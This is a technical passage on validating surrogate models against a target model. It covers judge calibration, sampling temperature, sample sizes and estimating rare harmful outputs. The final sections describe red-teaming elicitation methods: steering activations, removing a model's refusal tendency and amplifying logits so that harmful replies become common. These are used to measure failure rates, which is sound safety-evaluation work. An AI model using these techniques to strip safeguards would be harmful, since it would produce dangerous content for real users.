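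A surrogate's text may be especially unfamiliar to a judge. It might read smoothly but swap one name for another halfway through, or give the target's conclusion after an argument that doesn't support it. Suppose the judge's specificity is 80% on ordinary text but only 60% on the surrogate's. An observed equivalence of 85% then corresponds to a true figure of 82%, rather than the 87% calculated from the specificity on ordinary text. An evaluator who required at least 85% and used the ordinary-text specificity would wrongly pass the surrogate.

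People therefore need to label pairs that contain the surrogate's own rollouts, and a separate sample of target–target pairs for the baseline. Planted differences can't replace these labels, because they only test for faults that the evaluator thought of. A new version of the surrogate may have new faults, so it needs a new calibration set.

### How closely judges agree with people

Studies often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. A judge's kappa is best compared with the kappa between people, as in *Judge's Verdict* (2025). In that study, people agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.80, and a judge counted as human-like if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of theirs.

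Judges do well when the question is narrow. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a judge decided whether responses matched a known correct answer. It agreed with one person on 90.2% of responses and with another on 86.0%, while the two people agreed with each other on 95.7%. The *EUDAIMONIA* judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time about whether a response broke a rule. Its kappa with people was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between people.

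*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even a model with 4 billion parameters came close to human agreement when it compared answers with a reference, while models that had to judge correctness without one did worse. If equivalence means giving the same answer, the target's answer can serve as the reference, so this should be one of the easier comparisons. However, the study used questions with a single correct answer, which many prompts don't have.

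A judge model can agree with human raters on most answers and still give a biased score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people accepted, often for lack of detail, and accepted the remaining 0.9% that people rejected. Its sensitivity was therefore 85% and its specificity 97%. It scored the model at 62%, while people scored it at 72%. Reports should give sensitivity and specificity separately, since the agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the error.

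Judgements about reasoning are much less reliable. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asked people and three judges to rate analyses of human rights cases. Agreement between people on how comprehensive the analyses were was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on the label, a correction has no true value to recover. An evaluator who wants to compare reasoning may do better with narrower questions, such as whether both rollouts rely on the same precedent.

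In the health adviser study, several recent models used as judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The set-up may explain part of this difference, because the people compared pairs of answers while the judges mostly scored one answer at a time.

### Order, length and self-preference

A judge's label can depend on which text comes first, how long each text is, and whether a text resembles the judge's own writing. Equivalence is symmetric, so the order of a pair should never change the label. The evaluator can judge each pair in both orders and report how often the label changes.

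Length bias is harder to deal with. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and three model judges rate the verbosity of 25 models, meaning their use of unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge like this might label a surrogate's rollout different only because it is shorter. Evaluators can check for this by comparing equivalence rates for pairs of similar and dissimilar length, and by including copies of rollouts with padding that changes nothing important.

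Self-preference is a concern when the judge is the target or a closely related model. Contreras avoided it by not letting any judge rate models from its own developer. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol marked how fully four models, including itself, recalled obscure facts. It agreed with people on 92.6% of its own answers and on 90.1% to 93.4% of the others'. It rated its own answers as complete recall more often than people did, by 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other models. Self-preference would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is too small to be good evidence of it.

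Using several judges reduces random errors but not the errors they share. In the human rights study, the three judges agreed with one another far more than the human raters did (0.41 compared with 0.09), yet each judge's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human rating. Agreement among judges therefore can't replace a check against human labels.

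## How sampling temperature changes the result

A surrogate can look close to its target at one temperature and far from it at another. Lowering the temperature increases disagreement at some tokens and reduces it at others. It also changes what the models write, and therefore the contexts in which they are compared.

### Near-ties and confident predictions

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the gap is the first token's logit minus the second's. At temperature *T*, the model picks the first token with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/*T*)).

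In a near-tie, the target's gap might be +0.2 and the surrogate's −0.2, so the models narrowly prefer different tokens. In a confident case, the gaps might be 5 and 4, so both models strongly prefer the same token. The table shows the total variation between the two models.

| Temperature | Near-tie (+0.2 and −0.2) | Confident case (5 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
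| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | practically 0 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 |

Dividing the logits by a small temperature magnifies both gaps. In the near-tie, the two models then put almost all their probability on different tokens, while in the confident case they put it on the same token.

Lowering the temperature can increase the total variation between two models before reducing it. If the models choose between the same two tokens with logit gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.05 at temperature 1, 0.22 at temperature 0.1, and zero under greedy decoding, because both models prefer the same token.

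Under greedy decoding, the total variation at each position is either 0 or 1, so its average is the flip rate. In Felicio's data on compressed models, the flip rate was typically close to the average total variation at temperature 1. Greedy decoding and ordinary sampling therefore produced similar amounts of disagreement on the same text, but at different tokens. In a simple two-token model where logit gaps are spread evenly over a wide range and the surrogate shifts them all equally, the average total variation is the same at every temperature.

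Temperature can still change which of two surrogates looks better. In the password example, two of the imaginary surrogates have the same total variation from the target at temperature 1, but not at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Top two swapped | Almost never complies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 |

An evaluator who tested only at temperature 0.5 would prefer the surrogate that has almost lost the ability to comply.

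### KL divergence at different temperatures

KL divergence has a simple formula when the differences between the models are small. Let Δ*z*(*v*) be the surrogate's logit for token *v* minus the target's. Let *p* be the target's distribution at temperature *T*, and *q* the surrogate's at the same temperature. All averages below are over *p*.

1. The surrogate's probability for a token is the target's probability multiplied by e^(Δ*z*/*T*) and rescaled so that the total is one. The log ratio is therefore ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)] = ln E[e^(Δ*z*/*T*)] − Δ*z*(*v*)/*T*.
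2. Averaging over tokens gives KL = ln E[e^(Δ*z*/*T*)] − E[Δ*z*]/*T*.
3. When Δ*z*/*T* is small, the first term is approximately E[Δ*z*]/*T* + Var(Δ*z*)/(2*T*²). The averages cancel, which leaves

KL ≈ Var(Δ*z*) / (2*T*²).

The variance is taken over tokens drawn from the target at temperature *T*, so it also changes with temperature. Dividing by *T*² makes the KL divergence larger as the temperature falls. But if one token is clearly more likely than the others, almost every sampled token is soon that one, and the variance shrinks faster than *T*², which makes the KL divergence smaller.

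*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) derives an expression for how detectable a small change to a model is from its output. It proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, this detectability falls to zero if a single token is most likely and grows without limit if two tokens tie exactly for most likely.

The approximation works well for the near-tie at temperature 1, where it gives 0.0198 compared with an exact value of 0.0199. In the confident case at temperature 0.5, it gives 0.00009, less than half the exact value of 0.0002. It is accurate only when logit errors are small compared with the temperature, so it becomes less reliable as the temperature falls. Under greedy decoding, KL divergence is zero if the surrogate and the language model have the same top token, and infinite otherwise.

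If the gaps are evenly spread and the errors are small, the average KL divergence is proportional to 1/*T*. Halving the temperature would then double the average KL divergence but leave the average total variation unchanged, so KL figures measured at different temperatures are not comparable.

Chauvin and colleagues use near-ties to check whether a company has changed the model behind its service. They look for very short prompts that produce more than one first token in three attempts at temperature 0. They tested the method on altered copies of nine models, using five such prompts and three samples per prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 at telling altered copies from originals, while the MMD test with the Hamming kernel scored 0.61 at the same cost. The method scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

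Prompts with near-ties are too sensitive for deciding whether a surrogate is good enough, because almost any error can reverse a near-tie. But the result shows that a low-temperature score depends heavily on how many near-ties the prompts contain.

### Temperature also changes the prefixes

The calculations so far compare the models on a fixed prefix. An evaluator who has stored both models' logits can recompute those scores at any temperature without running the models again. However, the stored prefixes come from rollouts at the original temperature, so computing a sequence KL at a different temperature, such as 0.5, requires rollouts sampled from the target at that temperature.

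In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) show how much the prefixes can matter. They gave competition maths problems to several open reasoning models and sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated a 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of its answers, while its 32-billion-parameter teacher looped in 4%.

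One proposed cause is that the surrogate can't tell the right next step from several similar ones. Suppose the target takes the right step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. The surrogate learns the 0.3 correctly but splits the 0.7 evenly among five similar steps, giving each 0.14, so restating the fact becomes its most likely choice.

| Temperature | Target restates the fact | Surrogate restates the fact |
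|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| 0 (greedy) | never | always |

At temperature 1, the two models restate the fact equally often. Under greedy decoding, the surrogate may keep restating it indefinitely. Pipis and colleagues note that models assign higher probability to a repetition as it continues.

They also took one of the student's answers, cut it off just before the final loop, and had the teacher continue it greedily. The teacher made substantial progress instead of looping. This is a single example, but it suggests that the student's own predictions kept it in the loop.

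Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the student's answers were still longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that randomness helps a model escape loops without correcting the errors that cause them. A surrogate that never loops at temperature 0.8 may therefore still loop under greedy decoding. Comparing answer lengths can expose a problem that counting loops would miss.

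Fixed-text scores can predict agreement in some kinds of generation. In Felicio's speculative decoding tests, total variation on fixed text predicted how many drafted tokens the larger model would accept, with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. But in speculative decoding the larger model corrects every disagreement, so the draft model never continues from its own mistakes, unlike a surrogate in a rollout.

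### How each family of measure responds

Agreement length is defined for greedy continuations. Sampled continuations also diverge by chance, and sooner at higher temperatures. In the password example, two independent draws from the target match with probability 0.36 at temperature 2, 0.42 at temperature 1 and 0.50 at temperature 0.5. A surrogate's match rate can therefore rise as the temperature falls, even if the surrogate is no more faithful.

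**Divergence from token probabilities** requires the same sampling settings for both models. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), which tests draft models on long reasoning answers, applies temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 to both distributions before measuring their overlap. If one model decodes greedily and the other samples, the overlap becomes the probability that the sampling model picks the greedy model's top token, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows. The password target would then have an overlap of only 0.5 with an identical copy of itself.

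Comparisons of generated text miss rare behaviour at low temperatures. The target complies in about 10 of 100 samples at temperature 1, in about 2 at temperature 0.5, and never under greedy decoding.

**Task success** varies less between runs on the same problem as the temperature falls. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding problems, notes that this variance approaches zero at low temperature, and recommends estimating it at the temperature the evaluator will use. Greedy decoding can still exaggerate a difference between models. If success depends on a choice between two nearly tied tokens, the target might choose the right one 55% of the time at temperature 1 and the surrogate 45%. Under greedy decoding, the target would always succeed and the surrogate would always fail.

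**Judged equivalence** involves both the temperature of the models under test and that of the judge. Raising the models' temperature makes their replies more varied, so the judge will probably label fewer target–target pairs equivalent. The judge's temperature seems to matter less. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked 1,151 physics questions at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and its average error when marking without a solution stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 of the available marks. Greedy decoding is a sensible default for the judge because it adds no sampling noise.

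### Top-p and top-k truncation

Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Like top-p sampling, it sets all other probabilities to zero, so KL divergence is infinite whenever the first model can write a token that the second has removed.

A small difference between the target and the surrogate can make KL divergence infinite if it falls at the top-k cutoff. Suppose the target gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, and the surrogate gives them 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26. The total variation distance between them is 0.02. With top-k set to 2, the target keeps A and B while the surrogate keeps A and C. The distance rises to 0.34, and KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

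Even rare mismatches affect many long rollouts. If the target has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance at each position of picking a token that the surrogate has removed, about 63% of the target's 1,000-token rollouts are impossible under the surrogate.

Karvonen and colleagues run into the same problem in their seed-matched test, where a removed token scores infinity. They cap the score, and the choice of cap can change the number of tokens the test needs by more than a factor of five. Anyone who caps scores when reporting on a surrogate should state the cap and how often it applied.

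Truncation can also hide a difference. Setting top-p to 0.9 removes "complied" entirely from the outputs of both the password target and the surrogate that almost never complies, and the total variation between them falls from 0.10 to 0.006. The lower figure is accurate for the truncated models, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate would reproduce compliance without truncation.

The result also depends on whether the sampler applies the temperature before or after removing tokens, so two reports could list the same settings and describe quite different behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues describe a sampler that removes tokens first. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 2, it would never pick "complied". A sampler that applies the temperature first would give the top two tokens a combined probability of only 0.81, so it would keep "complied" and pick it 19% of the time.

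### Shared random numbers

When both models sample with the same random numbers, they tend to make the same choice wherever their probabilities are similar. This changes how their outputs are paired but does not bring the two distributions closer, because each model still produces every continuation with the same probability as it would with independent random numbers.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show how this can make task scores more precise. For the difference between two models' scores,

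variance with independent numbers = variance with shared numbers + 2 × covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the models succeed and fail together under shared numbers.

Suppose the target solves a problem 80% of the time and the surrogate 70%. If the two models are sampled with independent random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. If sharing random numbers made the target succeed every time the surrogate did, the models would differ 10% of the time and the variance would be 0.09. The expected difference would still be 10 percentage points, but the evaluator would need about a quarter as many samples for the same precision.

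In one set of experiments, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by 40% for two Llama models of different sizes and by up to 75% for more similar models, but there was almost no reduction for very different models. Sharing should therefore help more with a close surrogate than with a poor one, though the benefit may fade in long rollouts once the texts diverge. It doesn't help with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers.

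Sharing random numbers changes judged scores as well as their precision, because a judge compares particular pairs of answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a model choose the better of two answers, with ties allowed. Shared numbers produced 24% more ties than independent ones between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit copy. When they ranked six models by average win rate, these two tied for first with independent numbers, but the original alone came first with shared ones.

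Judged equivalence also depends on whether the rollouts share random numbers. In the two-token near-tie, the models pick the same token 90% of the time with shared numbers and about 50% of the time with independent ones. Two runs of the target with shared numbers should agree every time, apart from numerical noise. A baseline that includes ordinary sampling variation therefore requires independent seeds for both the target–target and target–surrogate pairs.

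### Temperature and task scores in practice

Experiments on classification tasks have found only small effects of temperature. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), GPT-4.1's accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.657 at temperature 0, 0.636 at temperature 1 and 0.650 at temperature 1.5. But at temperature 2, outputs often strayed too far from the required format to be usable. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked software requirements for faults. The median share of sound requirements it correctly passed stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 from temperature 0 to 1. Results still varied between runs at low temperatures.

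Reasoning tasks seem more sensitive to sampling settings. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that temperature and top-p changed accuracy substantially, especially on small benchmarks. It recommends running each model at its own best settings. That is reasonable for finding the stronger model, but a surrogate should match the target under the target's settings.

Tuning the surrogate's temperature can also hide errors by making an average match while the models still differ. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of compressed copies until their text had the same average loss under the original model as the original's own text. Tests based on that loss then did little better than chance at detecting the copies, while the seed-matched test still detected them. Tuning can also correct an error. If a surrogate's logits are all 10% too small, running it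 at temperature 0.9 exactly reproduces the target at temperature 1. This correction is legitimate if it is reported as part of the surrogate.

Run-to-run variation limits what a single sampled score can show. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times per benchmark with different seeds. Almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point, but on a benchmark with 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Helcig and colleagues put the variation of uncompressed models at about 1% of their scores under recommended sampling settings.

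A single greedy run isn't always more stable than sampling. Yuan and colleagues found that numerical differences between computer set-ups gave one reasoning model's greedy accuracy a standard deviation of 9 points on a small maths benchmark. They recommend either sampling several times and reporting error bars or running greedy decoding in FP32. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, explains that answers at temperature 0 vary only on items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability, while sampling can change an answer wherever the model is less than certain.

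None of these experiments tested an interpretable surrogate. The average score can also stay stable across several temperatures even if the outcomes on many individual problems change.

### Which settings to report

A report should give results for three settings, each with its own self-agreement baseline.

| Setting | Main use | Self-agreement baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The target's deployed settings | Behaviour that users see | Target run again with new seeds |
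| Greedy decoding | Agreement length, flips and loops | Target run again in another number format or batch size |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | KL divergence and rare behaviour | New seeds for generated text, another number format for probabilities |

Two sets of results are enough if the target is deployed with greedy decoding or untruncated sampling at temperature 1. For each setting, the report should state the temperature, any top-p or top-k values, the order in which the software applies them, and whether the models shared random numbers.

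When a target is available only through a company's service, an evaluator should compare its outputs at temperature 0 and at a very small positive temperature before describing the results as greedy. Chauvin and colleagues found that many services behaved differently at exactly 0 than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest, perhaps because the software treats zero as a special case.

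Researchers should also state which sampling settings the tolerance applies to. A surrogate might meet its tolerance at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 but fail at temperature 1 because it doesn't reproduce one of the target's rare behaviours. It could still support conclusions about a target deployed with the first settings, but not about what the target might do if someone changed them.

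## How many prompts and rollouts are needed

Every score described so far is an estimate from a limited number of prompts and rollouts. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many prompts to use and how often to sample each one. The best split depends on how much behaviour varies between prompts and how much it varies between rollouts of the same prompt.

### New prompts or repeated samples

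Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of noise. Suppose an evaluator draws *m* prompts at random and samples *k* rollouts from each. Let *B* be the variance between prompts in their true average scores, and *W* the average variance between rollouts of one prompt. The variance of the overall average is then

*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*).

More rollouts per prompt shrink only the *W* term. New prompts shrink both.

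If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 rollouts per model, with the standard error in percentage points. The last column gives the standard error for the difference in success rate between the target and a close surrogate, assuming this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. *B* is then only 0.01, while *W* is about 1/3 because both models contribute randomness.

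| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Target's success rate | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 250 × 4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 × 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 × 100 | 9.2 | 3.7 |

If new prompts are freely available, using them is always at least as good as repeating old ones. New prompts are much better for estimating the target's own success rate. For estimating the difference between two similar models, ten rollouts on each of 100 prompts are nearly as good as one rollout on each of 1,000, because the same prompts are hard for both models and that variation in difficulty cancels when their results are subtracted.

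Prompts often cost money, for example when an expert has to write them. If preparing a prompt costs as much as *c* rollouts from each model under test, the best number of rollouts per prompt is √(*cW*/*B*). With *c* = 3, this gives two or three rollouts per prompt for estimating the target's success rate and ten for estimating the difference. Repeated rollouts are also necessary for estimating success rates on individual prompts. If a claim concerns only the prompts tested, *B* drops out and repeats are as good as new prompts.

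Rewording a prompt can greatly change the probability of a rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Thousands of rollouts from the original wording would not have revealed this risk.

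Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. In the example with evenly spread success rates, if success depends on a single choice between two tokens, greedy decoding turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. *W* falls to zero, but Miller calculates that *B* triples to 1/4. Their total is the same as with one sampled rollout per prompt, and running more rollouts per prompt can no longer reduce it.

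### Tokens and related prompts are not independent

A hundred rollouts of 1,000 tokens provide fewer than 100,000 independent observations, because each token depends on the earlier ones. One unusual token can affect hundreds of later positions. If the first token determines whether the model complies, the other 999 add nothing to an estimate of how often it complies.

Suppose an evaluator measures the flip rate, the fraction of positions where the models' top tokens differ, on 100 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each. If flips at two positions in the same rollout have an average correlation of 0.01, the variance of the flip rate is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, times what it would be with independent tokens. The 100,000 tokens then give only as much precision as about 9,100 independent ones, and a standard error that ignored the correlation would be too small by a factor of about 3.3.

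The same applies to sequence KL. In Amini and colleagues' formula, the variance of the plain estimate is the variance of one rollout's log ratio divided by the number of rollouts, not the number of tokens. The evaluator should therefore compute one value per rollout, average the values for each prompt, and calculate the standard error across prompts.

Related prompts cause a similar problem, for example when a benchmark has several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error on a reading benchmark about three times larger. The Python library *evalci* (2026) compares evaluations using methods of this kind.

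### What each measure costs

For the next table, we assume 500 rollouts of 1,000 tokens per model. Generating text takes one forward pass per token, but scoring a finished text takes only one pass.

| Measure | Tokens generated | Extra scoring passes | Judge calls | Access needed | Main source of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement length | 500,000 | 500 | 0 | Target's greedy text, surrogate's top tokens | Prompts with near-ties |
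| Divergence, from probabilities | 500,000 | 500 | 0 | Both models' token probabilities | A few rollouts with extreme log ratios |
| Divergence, from text | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | Generated text | The wordings that happen to be sampled |
| Task success | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | Generated text and a program to check it | Choice of problems and chance successes |
| Judged equivalence | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500 | Generated text, a judge and human labels | Sampled replies and errors in calibrating the judge |

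The row for divergence from probabilities covers KL with the target first, and measuring the reverse direction as well doubles the figures in that row. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can reduce the number of rollouts needed without extra passes. A self-agreement baseline with new seeds adds 500,000 tokens to each of the last three rows and 500 judge calls to the last row.

Text comparisons can still be cheap. Gao and colleagues spent less than $1 on each audit of a hosted model. The human labels for judged equivalence may well cost more than the computation.

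### Sample size for task equivalence

In the earlier example of 500 maths problems, 20.4% of outcomes changed and the 90% interval extended 3.3 points on each side. A surrogate with that many changed outcomes could not have passed at a tolerance of 3 points, even if its accuracy exactly matched the target's.

To plan a larger test, suppose the true difference is zero and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points. The number of problems needed is

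*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.204 / 0.02² ≈ 4,400.

The 1.645 comes from running each of the two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failure, split equally between the two tests. The 0.204 is the variance of the difference on one problem, which equals the share of changed outcomes when the models are equally accurate.

| Changed outcomes | Tolerance | True difference | Problems needed |
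|---|---|---|---|
| 20.4% | 5 points | 0 | 700 |
| 20.4% | 2 points | 0 | 4,400 |
| 20.4% | 2 points | 1 point | 12,600 |
| 20.4% | 1 point | 0 | 17,500 |
| 8.7% | 2 points | 0 | 1,900 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of problems needed. If the surrogate's true average score differs from the model's by 1 point, which is within the tolerance, the number nearly triples because the difference is closer to the limit. A surrogate that changes fewer individual outcomes takes fewer problems to validate than one that matches only the average score.

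Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of problems needed to detect a true difference of a given size, which is about 4,000 for a difference of 2 points.

If the changed outcomes come from sampling, the evaluator can use fewer problems and run more rollouts on each. For example, if both models have the same success rate on every problem and the 20.4% is pure chance, ten rollouts per problem cut the number of problems needed to about 440, though the total number of rollouts stays the same. If each model always gives the same answer to a given problem, repeats add no information and the evaluator needs 4,400 different problems.

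### Counting rare behaviours

If *n* independent rollouts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. This is because, at a failure rate of *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After 500 rollouts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts if none fail, and about 47,000 if one does.

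Those rollouts have to be independent samples from the prompts the claim covers. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail 10% of the time and the others never do, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who runs one rollout on each of 30,000 random prompts has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Running 100 rollouts on each of 300 random prompts raises that chance to about 74%, because the sample usually contains no prompt that causes failures.

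Showing that both models' rates are below some limit also takes much less data than comparing the rates. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, with 80% power at the usual 5% level, takes

(1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

rollouts per model. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 470 million tokens for the two models. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes only about 2,300 rollouts per model.

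Real tests have needed about this many rollouts. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a security error in code written by Qwen3-8B, an open model. A sample of 2,000 rollouts typically contained no instances of the error, before or after fine-tuning against it. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts in total to show that the fine-tuning had made the error rarer.

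Judge errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 1,000, 30,000 rollouts produce about 30 false alarms. If the behaviour's true rate is 1 in 10,000, those same rollouts contain only about three real cases. People therefore need to check every flagged rollout.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues apply it to one prompt at a time:

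1. Build a proposal model in which the behaviour is common. They add a steering vector to the target's activations, calculated from the average difference between its activations on unsafe and safe examples.
2. Sample rollouts from the proposal and have a judge label them.
3. Give each harmful rollout a weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless rollouts count as zero.
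4. Average over all the rollouts.

Suppose a target leaks a password once in 10,000 rollouts, and the proposal leaks it half the time with the same mix of wordings. Each leak has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of 100 rollouts from the proposal leak the password, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the rate. Counting leaks in rollouts sampled from the target would take a million rollouts to be as precise.

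In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller because the proposal's wordings differ from the target's. Angell and colleagues matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They note that their direct counts, from 10,000 samples per request, were unreliable for the rarest behaviour.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs about e^KL samples, where KL is the KL divergence from the target distribution to the proposal distribution. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) explains that, when the failures being estimated are rare, the divergence is measured from the target's distribution over failures alone to the proposal's whole distribution.

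Direct sampling uses the target itself as the proposal, so the divergence is ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. The formula then gives 10,000 samples, about enough to see one failure. For the idealised password proposal, the divergence is ln 2, which gives two samples. These are roughly the sample sizes at which an estimate starts to work, and a precise estimate needs more samples.

If the proposal's wording of leaks also diverges from the target's by 5 nats, the number required rises to about 300. At 10 nats it is about 44,000, which is more than direct sampling needs. Divergence adds up over tokens, so long rollouts are a serious problem. Angell and colleagues reduce the divergence by switching from the proposal to the target after the first few tokens, so that later tokens add none. They also mix the target's token probabilities into the proposal's, and use a pilot sample to choose the settings.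 Their tests cover single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

A more dangerous problem arises when the proposal hardly ever generates a certain kind of failure. For one coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues' samples contained none of the faulty programs that the model produced in direct testing. Importance sampling estimated the failure rate at about 1/77 of the directly measured rate. The 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the measured rate, so it did not reveal the underestimate. On another task, one rare failure appeared in the sample with a very large weight, and the estimate was 11 times too high.

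### Extrapolating from elicited cases

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate for a given prompt. An evaluator may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be after release, when users send far more prompts than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the prompts that came closest to producing the behaviour:

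1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *p* that a rollout shows the behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the worst of *n* prompts, and convert the score back to a probability.

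If the line is straight, −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.001. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and the forecast is 0.006 for 10,000 prompts and 0.02 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output. They also assumed that the test prompts came from the same distribution as the prompts after release.

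*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. But it can underestimate the risk when the test set lacks a rare type of prompt that causes many failures. A surrogate and its target could have the same forecast and still differ on such prompts.

### Extrapolating along a path between models

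Logit-path extrapolation returns to the failure rate on a given prompt. It uses a less safe variant of the model, such as a copy from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse:

1. At each token, combine the two models' logits with a chosen weight on the original model, and sample from the result.
2. Measure the failure rate at several weights where failures are common enough to count.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate.
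4. Extend the line to a weight of 1, which is the original model.

If the failure rate is 10% at a weight of 0.4 and 1% at 0.6, the line predicts 0.1% at 0.8 and 0.01% for the original model.

In its developers' tests, the method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling to separate harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B would accept at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it would not. The tests used requests that the model had refused in 100 rollouts. This reduction applies to sorting prompts, so the method's estimated rates may be less precise than direct counts from 30 times as many rollouts.

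One objection is that the log failure rate of whole rollouts generally does not change linearly along the path, even though the log-odds between two tokens do, as Reichherzer and colleagues point out. Another is that the unsafe variant may fail in a different way from the target. Suppose the target states a password outright in 1 rollout in 100,000 and gives it away through hints in 9 in 100,000, while the unsafe variant only states it outright. The path can predict the rate of outright leaks perfectly and still underestimate the total rate by a factor of ten.

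Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, needs only one labelled batch. It reverses the change that safety fine-tuning made to a model's logits, often going well past their values before fine-tuning, until failures are common. The research company Goodfire had already found that amplifying the difference between two models' logits could make harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common.

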